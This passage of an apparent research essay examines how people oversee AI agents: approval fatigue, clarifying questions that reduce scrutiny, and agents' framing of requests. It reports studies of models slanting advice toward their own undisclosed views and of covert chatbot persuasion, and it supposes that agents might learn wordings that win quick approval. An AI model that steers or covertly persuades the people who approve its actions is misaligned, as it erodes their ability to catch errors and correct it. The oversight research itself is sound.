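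The people with standing rules saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but they blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was already at work. They approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected, though the experiment didn't test that. Approval fatigue is only part of the problem, because this group did worse with fewer prompts to answer.

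Someone could also exploit the habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Good questions can make people less careful

Clarifying questions give an agent information it needs, which is supposed to make them better than permission prompts, but they also affect the person who answers them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and half got the recommendation straight away.

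Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one case, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether she wanted to install it herself and then recommended a lock that suited her answer but would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
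| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They missed mistakes more often on topics it had asked about, accepting 60% of the recommendations with such a mistake and 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere.

This is partly reasonable, because the recommendations that followed questions matched people's preferences, while the others matched them only by chance. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more suitable recommendation. But real assistants combine the two in the same way, so the total effect is the one that matters in practice.

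If these acceptance rates held elsewhere, questions would have to reduce an assistant's mistakes by a quarter just to keep the number of accepted mistakes the same, since 0.75 × 52% is 39%. The methods described so far for valuing a question include what the agent learns from the answer and how much the interruption burdens the person, but none includes the question's effect on how closely the person will check the result.

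### How an agent's wording can steer the answer

An agent that needs disk space could ask "Shall I clear out the old backups?" or "These folders have no other copy. Should I keep them?" Both questions may be accurate, but they would probably get different answers. An agent that offers a choice between approaches, as Claude most often does when it stops, also decides which options to include, so the person may never hear about the others.

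Language models lean towards the side they would choose themselves when people ask them for advice. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, gave six models 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether a small team should use one programming interface or another. They made each model choose a side. Then, in new conversations, they had a user who leaned towards one side or the other ask for help with the question.

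Replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of cases when the user leaned against the model's view, and in 16% when the user leaned towards it. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view of its own. Yet all six models could argue either side at nearly full strength when the researchers assigned them one. The models differed a lot in how they gave advice, and on public policy three of them mostly followed the user's existing view.

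The experiment measured what the models wrote but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Two other experiments from 2026 measured changes of mind, though neither involved an agent asking for help.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In one of the four studies, elite debaters, including four world champions, argued for policies they had helped choose and researched for about eight paid hours. They moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another study, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

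The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and people could barely tell them apart. The effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

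A chatbot is much less persuasive when it has to hide its attempt to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shift was about one percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

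The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so. This rarity only partly explains the small effect, because even among people who did see it, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a long argument. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

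### What carries over to agents that ask for help

The reassuring part of Velez and colleagues' result may not apply to an agent that needs a decision from a person, because the agent raises the subject itself when the person has to choose. The person may also have no opinion yet on which database to use or which folder to delete. That could make them easier to sway than someone with a settled political view, although neither experiment tested this.

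The fact that persuasion fades is also less reassuring when people are approving an agent's actions. A voter can change her mind before the election, but if an agent persuades someone to approve a deletion, they can't undo it by changing their mind a month later.

However, both sets of researchers told their models to persuade people, and an agent that asks for help normally has no such instruction. Training could still give it a similar tendency, since an agent rewarded for finishing tasks might learn which wordings get quick approval. It might do this without anything like an intention to manipulate, and more easily if its interests differ from the person's.

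Hackenburg and colleagues' result on length suggests that keeping requests short could be a partial safeguard, since a 50-word request has room for fewer claims than a 300-word one. But the constrained AI was still about as persuasive as a coached debater, and a short request may leave out the reasons and doubts that make rich communication useful.

### Keeping the answer independent

Several designs try to protect the person's judgement, and the evidence for them is mixed.

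One way to work within these limits is to ask the person about fewer actions and have software check the rest. In Anthropic's test with paid testers, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. When the check blocks an action in auto mode, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. This saves the user's attention for unusual cases, but another AI system decides which cases those are. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

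Another approach is to show people what to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people using a web-browsing agent. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart of that process was the least helpful of three summaries. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, though a study this small could easily have missed a modest gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. HEAR's suggested corrections had also raised confidence more than success.

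Making people think before they accept an answer seems to help more. Zheng and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which prompting people to deliberate reduced over-reliance, although people liked those designs less. In other experiments they cite, people relied less on answers worded as uncertain, and rejected more wrong answers when they could see the sources. Questions that made people reason about a claim helped them recognise flawed claims. Explanations could make people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Most of these experiments tested advice rather than agents' requests, but they suggest that an agent should sometimes ask "What would make this the wrong folder to delete?" instead of "May I delete it?"

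An agent can also give people more control over the choices. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, which shows users an editable list of decisions before it starts, such as how to handle missing values, and suggests alternatives they may not have considered. Users can add their own items, so they aren't limited to the agent's options. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) proposes that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, so people can focus on the actions that can't be.

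There is little evidence that disclosure is enough to counter biased framing. Pradhan and colleagues cite a study in which telling users that a system was sycophantic changed their opinion of it but did not reliably reduce its influence on them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

If people can't reliably correct for an agent's framing, someone else has to check for it. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) deducts points from assistants that make an important decision for the user, and fewer points from those that steer the user with leading statements. Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits, because covert persuasion must appear somewhere in a chatbot's text. Pradhan and colleagues' method could be adapted for agents that ask for help. Auditors would find out which option an agent prefers, then check whether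 its questions make that option sound better than the facts justify. They would also have to check what the agent left out, which is harder because there is no biased sentence to find when an option is missing.
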